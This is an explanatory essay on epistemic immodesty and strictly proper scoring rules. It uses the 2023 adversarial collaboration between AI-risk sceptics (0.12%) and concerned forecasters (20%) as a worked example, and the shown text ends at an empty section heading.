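# Epistemic immodesty and the AI risk split: why each rational camp expects its own credences to be the most accurate

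## The two camps and their probabilities of AI catastrophe

Epistemic immodesty means expecting one's own degrees of confidence to be more accurate than any specific alternative. The term comes from formal epistemology, which uses probability theory to study rational belief, and it doesn't imply arrogance. On the usual measures of accuracy, everyone whose probabilities obey the rules of probability is immodest in this sense. This is most puzzling when well-informed people give very different probabilities to the same event, as they do for a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI). Among people who have studied the matter closely and know the same arguments, some put the chance that AI ends human civilisation this century at one in five or more, while others put it near one in a thousand.

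### Credence, updating and expectation

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, given as a number from 0 to 1 or as a percentage. Someone who thinks rain is rather unlikely tomorrow might have a credence of 0.3 in it. Credences are coherent when they obey the laws of probability, so to be coherent, this person must have a credence of 0.7 in no rain. A credence of 0.8 in no rain would make them incoherent whether or not it rained. A coherent person also can't think a catastrophe before 2050 is more probable than one before 2100, since the later deadline covers everything the earlier one does. Coherence only requires credences to be consistent with each other, so a coherent person could have a credence of 20% or 0.12% in AI catastrophe.

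A prior is the set of credences someone holds before considering a body of evidence, and updating is changing those credences in response to the evidence. The standard rule is to multiply the prior credence in each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a magician and a shopkeeper see the same coin land heads once, and both use this rule to update on whether it is fair or has heads on both sides. The magician, who began with a credence of 0.5 in the trick coin, ends at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67. The shopkeeper, who has hardly ever seen a trick coin and began at 0.01, ends at about 0.02.

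The expected value of a quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by one's credence in it. A raffle ticket with a one in ten chance of paying £50 has an expected value of £5. A person's own future credence also has an expected value. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe someone whose credence in AI catastrophe is 25% and who sees a 20% chance of a development that would lower it to 6.2%. If the development doesn't happen, the credence rises to 29.7%. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%, is still 25%. A coherent person who plans to update by the standard rule can expect to change their mind, but the expected value of their future credence must equal their current credence. For the same reason, someone who starts at 0.1% cannot coherently see more than a 10% chance of ever rising above 1%.

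### Eight weeks of argument

The 20% and 0.12% figures come from an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and released its report in March 2024. A journal version by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

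The study grew out of a forecasting tournament that the Institute held in 2022. Superforecasters, generalists chosen for their skill at predicting world events, gave a median probability of 0.38% to human extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and months of discussion with rewards for persuasive arguments changed neither group's forecasts much. For the follow-up, the researchers chose people who disagreed even more. The sceptical camp consisted of eleven tournament participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons for it. The eleven members of the concerned camp were AI safety researchers and other researchers with knowledge of AI, whom the organisers expected to give probabilities above 10%. Many of them were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

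All 22 participants gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Over eight weeks the participants read background material and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks they also met an opponent by video and had to summarise that opponent's view. The sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from the AI company DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

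| Probability of AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptical camp | Concerned camp |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Persuasion explains little of even the camps' small movement towards each other. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after GPT-4's release that spring. Only one cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, the rate at which other species died out after humans arose. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. At the end, the concerned camp's median was still about 167 times the sceptics' median.

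Critics of the 2022 tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for concern. Rosenberg and colleagues regard their study as moderate evidence against that explanation. The participants spent far longer on this one question, and in a closing survey each camp could state the other's best arguments much as its members would have. Concerned participants reported that sceptics think it very hard to kill everyone and distrust theory without real-life examples. Sceptics reported the concerned camp's arguments that AI has progressed faster than predicted and that alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is technically difficult. Most members of each camp were satisfied with the other, though three of the eleven concerned participants were not.

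The researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and the match was imperfect. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned camp's list, that survival itself requires many things to go right. This omission is important. Sceptics thought extinction was improbable because it needs a long series of failures, while concerned participants applied the same reasoning to survival. Which outcome seems improbable depends on which one a person treats as the default. The researchers allow that there may be a deeper understanding than the ability to summarise an opponent's view, and that it may take more than two months to reach.

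### What the camps disagree about

Both camps expect very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The camps disagree about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with the median concerned participant answering 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

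Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to views that have little to do with AI itself. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid end to humanity improbable from the outset. The concerned camp started from a different precedent, the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continents. The camps also disagreed about theoretical arguments with many steps. Concerned participants gave them weight, while sceptics doubted that they help much in predicting the future and wanted to see dangerous capabilities demonstrated. The choice of precedent looks like a difference in priors, and the dispute over long arguments is about how far to update on hearing one.

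The gap between the camps depends more on timing than the headline figures suggest. The researchers also asked about a wider group of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction through AI, a halving of the population, or very low human well-being. The medians were 40% for the concerned camp and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned camp places most of its probability before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs across the millennium. Severity explains less of the gap. The median probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 32% for the concerned camp and 1% for the sceptics, which is closer than on existential catastrophe but still a wide gap. The participants also did not expect the short-term test questions they devised to settle much of the disagreement by 2030.

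*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025 and since revised, offers similar evidence from public debate. The study used language models to extract the arguments about AI risk made by guests on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme. The models broke each argument into premises and sorted them into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The study then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find the premises on which each pair disagreed. On existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of these basic disagreements but only 29% of the premises, while forecasts made up 26% of the disagreements and 11% of the premises. Current facts accounted for 19% of the disagreements, half their share of the premises, and values accounted for 11% of the disagreements.

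Koçak and colleagues summarise the split as one between design and emergence. Many optimists treat AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate. They argue that it lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because it did not evolve, and that its builders can correct faults as they go. Pessimists see AI as a process that produces abilities and failures its makers do not foresee, and they think a system more capable than people may end up with goals incompatible with human survival. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will increase gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people would get a second chance after a serious failure.

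Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and language models did most of the sorting, though two human coders checked the extracted arguments of thirty speakers. Still, the result agrees with what the adversarial collaboration found when it put opponents in direct contact. The camps agree that extinction would be terrible, but they have different credences in the claim that it will happen. That claim is either true or false, so the accuracy of their probabilities matters in a way it would not if they mainly disagreed about how bad extinction would be.

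### Opinion in 2026

AI has advanced a long way since the spring of 2023, and a larger group of experts now gives regular forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced this group, which then had 339 members from industry, academia and elsewhere. The panel answers a new set of questions in each wave. In the ninth wave, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the organisers asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

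They asked for the probability under two scenarios for 2030, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The third row of the table gives the experts' medians with no scenario assumed, from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

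| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before one of this scale occurred. The risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The gap between the camps of 2023 was 167-fold, so disagreement about how capable AI will be in 2030 could explain only part of a gap that large.

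These percentages are not comparable to the 20% and the 0.12%, because a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is much less severe than extinction or permanent collapse. The wording made a large difference in the 2022 tournament, where the AI experts' median was 3% for extinction and 12% for a catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was 0.38% and 2.13%. Estimates rise again when the threshold is lower. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, "catastrophic" can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030 if current practices continue.

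The panel's medians also don't show how widely the experts' estimates vary. A median of 5% could come from a few hundred people who all say something close to 5%, or from two groups far apart. Public statements range widely. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the panel's figures with a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributes to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Harford also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

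### How far there are two camps

The division into two camps is a simplification built into the study that supplied these figures. Its organisers recruited people they expected to fall below 1% or above 10%, so the gap between the groups does not show how opinion is distributed outside the study. With eleven people on each side, each median is a single participant's answer. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 2.4%, while the sceptics' own estimates differed by a factor of 20,000. One sceptic considered a 1% risk high, and another objected to the label because sceptics worry about AI too.

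The split is not between forecasters and AI experts either. Two of the eleven sceptics were domain experts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports few differences between the superforecasters and the experts on the newer panel. The estimates of 20% and 0.12% are best read as two points on a wide range. They are far enough apart to make the problem clear, and the people who held them had listened to each other's arguments.

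Suppose both camps are rational, and each expects its own probability of AI catastrophe to be the most accurate. Does that give either camp any reason to think it is the one that is right?

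## Why coherent credences expect themselves to be the most accurate

A plain belief is accurate if it is true and inaccurate if it is false. A 20% credence in AI catastrophe by 2100 can't be true or false, whatever happens, but it can be closer to the truth or further from it. A scoring rule is a formula that measures a credence's inaccuracy as a penalty once the truth is known, so lower scores are better. Truth usually counts as 1 and falsehood as 0, so they are on the same scale as the credence.

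The Brier score, which meteorologists have used since 1950 to judge weather forecasts, is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster with a credence of 0.3 in rain gets a penalty of (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, if it rains, and 0.3², or 0.09, if it stays dry. The forecaster's expected penalty is therefore 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. The forecaster can use the same weights to work out the expected penalty for other people's credences. A colleague with a credence of 0.5 gets 0.25 either way. Another colleague, with a credence of 0, gets 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, for an expected penalty of 0.3. The forecaster therefore expects 0.3 to be a more accurate credence than either colleague's.

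A little algebra extends this to every other credence. Let p be a person's own credence in a claim and q any credence at all. The person expects q to incur

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplied out, this is p − 2pq + q². Adding and subtracting p² turns it into

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from the person's own uncertainty and doesn't contain q, so no choice of q can reduce it. The second term is the squared gap between the two credences, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. So the expected penalty is smallest only when q equals p.

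An expected penalty is an average weighted by probability, so a person can expect a lower penalty than a rival while thinking that the rival will probably do better. For example, a colleague might have a credence of 0.2 in rain when the forecaster's is 0.3. If it stays dry, which the forecaster thinks is 70% likely, the colleague's penalty is 0.04 and the forecaster's is 0.09. If it rains, the colleague's is 0.64 and the forecaster's is 0.49. The difference in rain is large enough to outweigh the difference in dry weather, even though rain is less likely, so the forecaster calculates an expected penalty of 0.21 for their own credence and 0.22 for the colleague's.

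### From one claim to many

The logarithmic score works the same way as the Brier score. It gives a credence q the penalty −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. Confident mistakes incur much harsher penalties than under the Brier score, and a credence of 0 in a truth incurs an infinite one. Someone with credence p expects q to incur −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and this too is smallest only at q = p. With a credence of 0.3, the forecaster expects a penalty of about 0.61 for their own credence and 0.69 for a colleague's credence of 0.5.

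A scoring rule is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects a lower penalty for their own credences than for any other specific set of credences in the same claims. The term comes from economics. If an employer docks a forecaster's pay by a strictly proper rule, the forecaster has no reason to announce anything but their real credence. The philosopher James M. Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), uses these rules to evaluate credences themselves, whether or not anyone announces them or gets paid.

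For several claims, the Brier penalties add up. Each claim contributes p(1 − p) + (p − q)² to the expected total, so departing from one's own credence in any claim raises that total. Coherence matters because the calculation uses the credences as weights. If someone has a credence of 0.3 in rain and 0.8 in no rain, the weights add up to 1.1, and the usual definition of an expected value doesn't apply.

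There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they need not treat both kinds of mistake alike. Joyce describes a method for constructing them, which he credits to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. One rule it produces has a penalty of (1 − q)³ if the claim is true and (3q² − 2q³) ÷ 2 if it is false. Under this rule, the penalty is 1 for a credence of 0 in a truth, but only a half for a credence of 1 in a falsehood. Someone who thinks it twice as bad to rule out a real catastrophe as to be sure of an imaginary one might choose this rule, and they would still expect their own credence to incur the lowest penalty.

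The restriction to rivals with opinions about the same claims matters. Pérez Carballo (2023), in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*, points out that when Brier penalties are added up, every uncertain opinion adds to the expected penalty. The forecaster would therefore expect to do better by having no opinion about rain. He also proves that no reasonable measure makes every coherent person expect to be more accurate than every rival, whatever claims the rivals have opinions about. The two AI camps gave probabilities for the same claim, so this doesn't affect the comparison between 20% and 0.12%.

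### Immodesty, certainty and deference

A forecaster can be immodest without thinking highly of their own forecasts. For example, a forecaster with a credence of 0.5 is immodest but knows that their Brier penalty will be 0.25, the same as that of someone who answers 0.5 to every question.

Immodesty also doesn't require certainty that one's credences are the rational ones. The derivation uses only p and q, with no term for how well p fits the evidence or how sure the person is that it does. In *Guesswork*, Horowitz (2026) describes immodesty as a fit between a set of credences and a way of assessing accuracy, and denies that rational people must have any belief about how accurate their own beliefs are. The forecaster at 0.3 can wonder whether they have read the evidence correctly, and this kind of doubt helps explain how rational people's credences could diverge. They can also accept that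 a colleague at 0.4 is just as reasonable, because expecting one's own credence to be the most accurate is compatible with thinking that the evidence permits more than one. Joyce, for example, requires immodesty but does not hold that the evidence always singles out one rational credence.

An immodest agent can still defer to others. As Daoust notes in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* (2020), a patient who adopts a doctor's opinion after the doctor has run tests is not modest in the technical sense, because trusting the doctor can be part of the patient's own best way of forming beliefs. The derivation rules out expecting some particular number, such as 0.5, to be more accurate than one's own credence, but it allows one to expect more accuracy from whatever number a better-informed person turns out to hold.

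### The case for immodesty

The term "immodest" comes from a 1971 paper by the philosopher David Lewis about inductive methods, which are rules for getting from evidence to credences. Lewis compared them to consumer magazines. Horowitz extends the comparison by imagining a magazine that recommends one toaster but also recommends a rival magazine that prefers a different toaster. A reader who trusts the first magazine completely can't follow all of its advice. Similarly, anyone who trusts a method that rates a rival above itself has a reason to abandon it for the rival. The comparison assumes that both magazines test the same products with the same information, since a magazine could reasonably recommend a rival with a larger testing budget. A magazine must recommend itself to be trustworthy, but that isn't enough, because a worthless magazine can do so too.

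Joyce, adapting an argument of Gibbard's, applies this idea to credences. People use their credences to estimate things, including how accurate various credences are. If someone estimates that another set of credences is more accurate than their own, their own beliefs give them a reason not to rely on those beliefs. Joyce compares this to the oddity of believing "it's raining, but I don't believe it's raining". In Gibbard's version, which concerns action, someone about to face a long series of bets at varying odds must choose a set of credences to bet with. They expect to win the most with their own credences, and if they expected to win more with others, their own would be no use as a guide.

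Joyce needs two principles to get from here to strictly proper rules. The first is that a scoring rule shouldn't make people modest about credences that are clearly rational in their circumstances. The second is that no coherent set of credences is irrational in all circumstances. Joyce supports the second by noting that, for any set of probabilities, someone could learn that these are the objective chances and know nothing else relevant, and that person ought to adopt them as credences. Together the principles imply that an acceptable rule makes every coherent set of credences immodest.

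The philosopher Alan Hájek objects that some claims may not have objective chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* extends the objection to ethics and mathematics, where it's hard to see what a claim's chance would be. The objection is weaker for AI catastrophe, which is an event like an earthquake or a war.

Lewis's argument also has a gap, because it shows that people shouldn't expect a rival to do better than they will, but not that they shouldn't expect a tie. A rule is weakly proper if no coherent person ever expects a rival to beat them, and strictly proper if no coherent person even expects a tie. Pruss (2022) says the weaker condition is quite plausible, while the stronger one is harder to defend philosophically. Daoust thinks Lewis's argument supports only the weaker one, and compares this to a donkey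 between two equally good stacks of hay, which has no reason to think the left one is better.

*Strict Propriety is Weak* (Campbell-Moore and Levinstein, 2021) closes most of this gap. It shows that a weakly proper rule must be strictly proper if moving a credence closer to the truth always lowers the penalty, and if the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for single claims.

Suppose that, for a single claim, someone at 20% expected 40% to do exactly as well as their own credence. The penalty a person expects 40% to incur is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the penalty if the claim is true and the penalty if it is false, so its graph against that person's credence is a straight line. The same holds for 30%. Under a weakly proper rule, people at 20% and at 40% can't expect 30% to beat 40%, so the line for 30% is no lower than the line for 40% at those two points. Someone at 30%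 can't expect 40% to beat their own credence, so the line for 30% is no higher at the midpoint. Two straight lines can meet these conditions only if they are the same line. But then 30% and 40% would incur the same penalty if the claim were true, even though 40% is closer to the truth.

Horowitz gives a more intuitive reason to rule out ties. Someone who rated two credences as equally accurate could switch between them at will, without new evidence.

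### Whether the choice of rule assumes the conclusion

Some sensible-looking measures are not proper. The simplest is the absolute distance between the credence and the truth, which the philosophers Patrick Maher and Paul Horwich have defended. Someone with a credence of 20% expects its distance from the truth to be 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. They expect the distance for a credence of 0% to be only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.2. Anyone with a credence between 0% and 50% therefore expects to improve their score by moving to 0%. The median members of both AI camps would expect a credence of 0% in the risk to be more accurate than their own.

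Other powers of the distance also make people modest. The table shows which credence someone at 20% expects to do best under five rules.

| Scoring rule | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected best by someone at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 1 − q | q | 0% |
| Distance to the power 1.5 | (1 − q)^1.5 | q^1.5 | 5.9% |
| Brier | (1 − q)² | q² | 20% |
| Distance cubed | (1 − q)³ | q³ | 33.3% |
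| Logarithmic | −ln q | −ln(1 − q) | 20% |

In *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, Daoust and Côté-Bouchard use the second and fourth of these rules to argue that accuracy alone can't justify preferring strictly proper ones. All five rules give the lowest penalty to a credence of 1 in a truth and the highest to a credence of 0 in it, and all lower the penalty as a credence approaches the truth. They differ in how they treat risk, as exams do. A medical school that wants to discourage guessing may deduct marks for wrong answers, while another school doesn't, but both reward correct answers. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue that philosophers who exclude three of the five rules because they make people modest are valuing coherence or self-trust as well as accuracy.

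The charge is partly right. Immodesty is true by definition under a strictly proper rule, and the algebra only confirms that the Brier score is such a rule. Some philosophers assume strict propriety openly. *Accuracy-First Epistemology without Additivity* notes that in 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace made it their only requirement on measures of accuracy. Intuition about cases doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose that three claims are all true, and that one weather channel gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 while another gives them 1, 1 and 0.1. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard would rather watch the second channel, but its total Brier penalty is higher, at 0.81 against 0.77.

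Absolute distance has a more serious defect than making people modest. Suppose exactly one of three claims is true. Someone who gives each a credence of 1/3 gets a total penalty of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or 4/3, whichever claim is true. Someone who is certain that all three are false, and so gives each a credence of 0, gets a total penalty of 1. The second person always gets the better score, even though the claims can't all be false. Anyone who thinks a measure of accuracy shouldn't favour an impossible view in every case therefore has a reason to reject absolute distance that doesn't depend on immodesty. A defender of the measure could reply that this assumes coherent credences are better, which is one of the things accuracy arguments are supposed to prove.

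Another argument for strictly proper rules starts from frequencies. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926 that someone who always has the same credence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome had best set it to the proportion that are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Williams and Pettigrew turned this remark into a test. For example, if two of three claims are true and a person must give all three the same credence q, the most accurate choice should be 2/3. The Brier score passes because its total penalty, 2(1 − q)² + q², is smallest at q = 2/3. Absolute distance fails because its total, 2(1 − q) + q, is smallest at q = 1. Among continuous rules that add up a penalty for each claim, exactly the strictly proper ones pass.

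Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object to an earlier version of this approach, arguing that matching frequencies is a separate goal from accuracy. In their example, one of two mushrooms is wholesome. Bonnie gives each a credence of 0.5, which matches the frequency. Clyde gives the wholesome one 0.9 and the other 0.2, and is more accurate without matching the frequency. The newer test avoids this example because it only compares people who give every claim the same credence. Critics can still ask why accuracy should require matching frequencies even in that case.

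The practical route starts from decisions rather than from a view about accuracy. Suppose a bookmaker offers a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price between nothing and £1, with every price equally likely. Someone with credence q buys the ticket whenever the price is below q. If it rains, their mistake is to have refused at prices above q, and the average loss is (1 − q)² ÷ 2. If it stays dry, their mistake is to have bought at prices below q, and the average loss is q² ÷ 2. These losses are half the Brier penalties. Levinstein (2017) uses a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish to show more generally that, under some natural assumptions, averaging the losses from all the decisions a credence might guide produces a proper scoring rule.

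This is the best answer to the charge of circularity, because the bookmaker's offer doesn't depend on assuming that people should rate their own credences highly. But it measures how useful credences are, not how accurate they are. Gibbard concluded that immodesty reflects the value of credences as a guide to action more than a pure concern for truth, and Daoust and Côté-Bouchard point out that some inaccurate credences are useful and some accurate ones are pointless. The difference may not matter much for probabilities of AI catastrophe, since people want them mainly to decide what to do.

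Horowitz tries to derive immodesty without scoring rules or bets. Credences count as accurate to the extent that they lead to true guesses when a person must choose between two claims. Suppose the forecaster at 0.3 faces an exam with one such choice, unseen in advance, and may use any set of credences to answer it. One option is to use a colleague's credences, which are identical except for a 0.2 in rain. The choice might be between the claim that it will rain and the claim that one of 25 chosen tickets will win a fair lottery of 100. The colleague's credences favor the lottery claim, while the forecaster thinks rain is more likely. The forecaster would expect the colleague's credences to produce a worse guess on some questions and a better guess on none, and so should use their own.

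The argument only works for people with opinions about a great many claims. Between any two credences, there must be a third that they assign to some claim, like the one about the lottery tickets. Horowitz imagines two people, Tim and Jim, who have opinions only about rain, with credences of 0.8 and 0.6. Both always guess rain, so neither has a reason to prefer their own credence. Horowitz suggests that rational people have opinions about enough claims, because they should allow for coins with any bias. This is still a strong assumption, and measuring accuracy with the Brier score doesn't require it.

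Horowitz also defends accuracy measures against the charge that they have immodesty built in, arguing that they should. If a theory implies that rational people expect other credences to be more accurate than their own, Horowitz thinks it has misdescribed either rational credence or accuracy. On that view, someone who holds a credence of 20% and measures accuracy by absolute distance isn't measuring what matters about credences. Because the view makes immodesty part of what it is to have a credence, immodesty can't also be an achievement.

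### Vague opinions and limited powers

So far every credence has been an exact number. Many people who give a probability of AI catastrophe would find it hard to defend 20% rather than 19%, and Geoffrey Hinton's doubts about any such estimate suggest that some have no exact number in mind. Philosophers represent such opinions as imprecise credences, often as ranges. For example, suppose an urn holds ten balls and you know only that at least three are red. The evidence supports a credence of at least 0.3 that the next ball drawn will be red, but arguably nothing more exact than the range from 0.3 to 1.

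Strict immodesty fails when credences are ranges rather than single numbers. In *Scoring imprecise credences* (2016), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler build on a result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane to prove that no reasonable measure of accuracy can make everyone with an imprecise credence expect it to be more accurate than every alternative. They assume that penalties for inaccuracy are numbers, that they depend only on the opinion and the truth, and that similar opinions receive similar penalties.

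Suppose two ranges received the same penalty when the claim is true. Whichever did at least as well when the claim is false would then be at least as accurate in every case, so someone who held the other range could not regard their own as uniquely best. Each range would therefore need a different penalty for the case where the claim is true. But a range has both a lower and an upper end, and no continuous rule can assign a different single number to every such pair.

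Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler propose to keep only mild immodesty, on which rational people regard their own opinion as one of the best, though not necessarily the single best. They also argue that Joyce's argument about self-undermining credences supports only this mild form. Oddly, any measure that meets their conditions must score a range as if it were some exact credence within it, such as its midpoint. A forecaster whose opinion about AI catastrophe runs from 5% to 35% could then receive the same penalty as one who says 20%. If the measure uses the midpoint, that forecaster would still expect a credence of 0.12% to be less accurate than their own range, so imprecision weakens immodesty about nearby credences more than about distant ones.

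Daoust describes another kind of exception, for people with limited time and mental energy. A jury of 99 hears the evidence and votes without discussion. Each juror reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, independently of the others, so the majority is right at least 99.99% of the time. Before anyone announces the result, Nicolas, one of the jurors, could work out the majority's verdict by examining the evidence as each of the 99 would. At five minutes each, this would take more than eight hours. Daoust argues that Nicolas may reasonably keep his own way of judging evidence, although he knows that a better one is available. The majority's reliability depends on jurors doing this, because it comes from combining their individual judgements.

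Nicolas is modest about his method, not about any particular conclusion. Daoust grants that something is wrong with believing a claim while thinking that disbelief would be more accurate, and leaves open whether people with unlimited powers must be immodest about their methods too. The case therefore doesn't conflict with the Brier derivation, but it shows that a person can rate someone else's way of thinking above their own without being able to name any belief they ought to change.

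### Self-praise

Pettigrew (2021), in *How permissive is rationality?*, denies that it counts in favour of a person's credences that they come out best by their own standard, even if immodesty is part of being rational. If a set of credences is bad, coming out uniquely best by its own standard "seems just another vice to add to its collection". He compares immodesty to arrogance, which may be excusable in someone who is very competent but not in someone who isn't.

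Pettigrew thinks coherent credences are good because they avoid a particular flaw. Under a strictly proper rule, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that incurs a lower penalty whatever happens. For example, someone with credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.8 in no rain incurs a total Brier penalty of 1.13 if it rains and 0.13 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.25 and 0.75 would incur 1.125 and 0.125, so they would be more accurate either way. No coherent set of credences has a rival that is sure to incur a lower penalty. This gives a reason to be coherent, but it doesn't favor 20% over 0.12% or the reverse, because either can belong to a coherent set.

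Someone who is 99% confident that the moon is made of cheese, and 1% confident that it isn't, also expects their own credences to be the most accurate. They expect a Brier penalty of 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, which is far lower than the 0.21 the forecaster expects for a sensible opinion about the rain.

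## What each camp expects, worked out in numbers

The median members of the two camps, at 20% and 0.12%, can each calculate the expected penalty for both credences. The table gives the Brier penalty for each credence in both outcomes, followed by the average each camp expects. The camps agree on the penalty in each outcome but weight the outcomes differently.

| Credence | Penalty if catastrophe comes | Penalty if it doesn't | Concerned camp expects | Sceptical camp expects |
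|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.1600 | 0.0407 |
| 0.12% | 0.9976 | 0.0000014 | 0.1995 | 0.0012 |

The concerned camp expects a squared error of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16 for itself and 0.2 × 0.9976 + 0.8 × 0.0000014 = 0.1995 for the sceptics. The sceptics do the same calculation with weights of 0.0012 and 0.9988 in place of 0.2 and 0.8. Each camp expects to beat the other by 0.0395, the square of the 0.1988 gap between their credences. This is the (p − q)² term from the proof of immodesty, which is the same whichever camp does the calculation.

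### Better on average, but probably further from the truth

Like the rain forecaster at 0.3 whose colleague was at 0.2, the concerned camp expects to be more accurate than the sceptics, but it is 80% confident that they will get the better score, because their figure is closer to the truth if no catastrophe comes. The concerned camp's penalty is lower by 0.3576 if catastrophe comes, and the sceptics' is lower by 0.04 if it doesn't. Weighted by the concerned camp's credences, these differences are 0.0715 and 0.032, which gives the concerned camp its expected margin of 0.0395. The sceptics, by contrast, expect the lower penalty and are also 99.88% confident that their figure will be the closer one.

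The distinction matters in forecasting contests with a single prize. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters with credences of 0.8 and 0.9 in an event. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks is 20% likely. By announcing a credence above 0.9, the first forecaster would win if the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. A concerned participant competing against a sceptic could do much the same by announcing 0.1%, just below the sceptic's 0.12%. By the participant's own reckoning, this would raise their chance of winning from 20% to 80%, but also raise their expected penalty from 0.16 to nearly 0.2. The winner of a real contest in 2017, to predict college basketball results, described modelling the other entries as well as the games.

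Witkowski and colleagues restore the incentive to be honest by drawing the winner at random, with chances that depend on the scores. With two entrants, each starts with a 50% chance and gains or loses half the difference between their Brier penalties. The concerned camp would have a 67.9% chance of the prize after a catastrophe and a 48% chance otherwise. Each camp, averaging over the two outcomes with its own credences, calculates its own chance of winning as just under 52%.

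Horowitz reports an objection from Selim Berker that this kind of averaging treats rational belief as a gamble in which gains on one bet can make up for losses on another. But the probability of being closer to the truth would be a poor replacement for the average. Someone with a credence of 20% thinks any lower credence is 80% likely to be closer to the truth, so this standard would require them to lower it to 0%.

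Horowitz's own account judges credences by the guesses they lead to and uses no penalties. A guess counts only when exactly one of the two options is true. Suppose the camps must choose between AI catastrophe and the claim that a raffle ticket with a 5% chance will win. The concerned camp guesses catastrophe and the sceptics guess the ticket. The concerned camp's credences imply a 19% chance that catastrophe comes and the ticket loses, and a 4% chance that the ticket wins and catastrophe doesn't come. If the guess counts, the concerned camp is therefore about 83% confident that its guess is true. The sceptics are about 98% confident in theirs.

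This answers part of Berker's objection, because each camp thinks it is probably right on each question that counts. But the trade-off returns over many questions. If there is no catastrophe, the concerned camp loses only the few questions whose tickets win. If there is a catastrophe, it wins every question whose ticket loses, which is most of them.

### The logarithmic score

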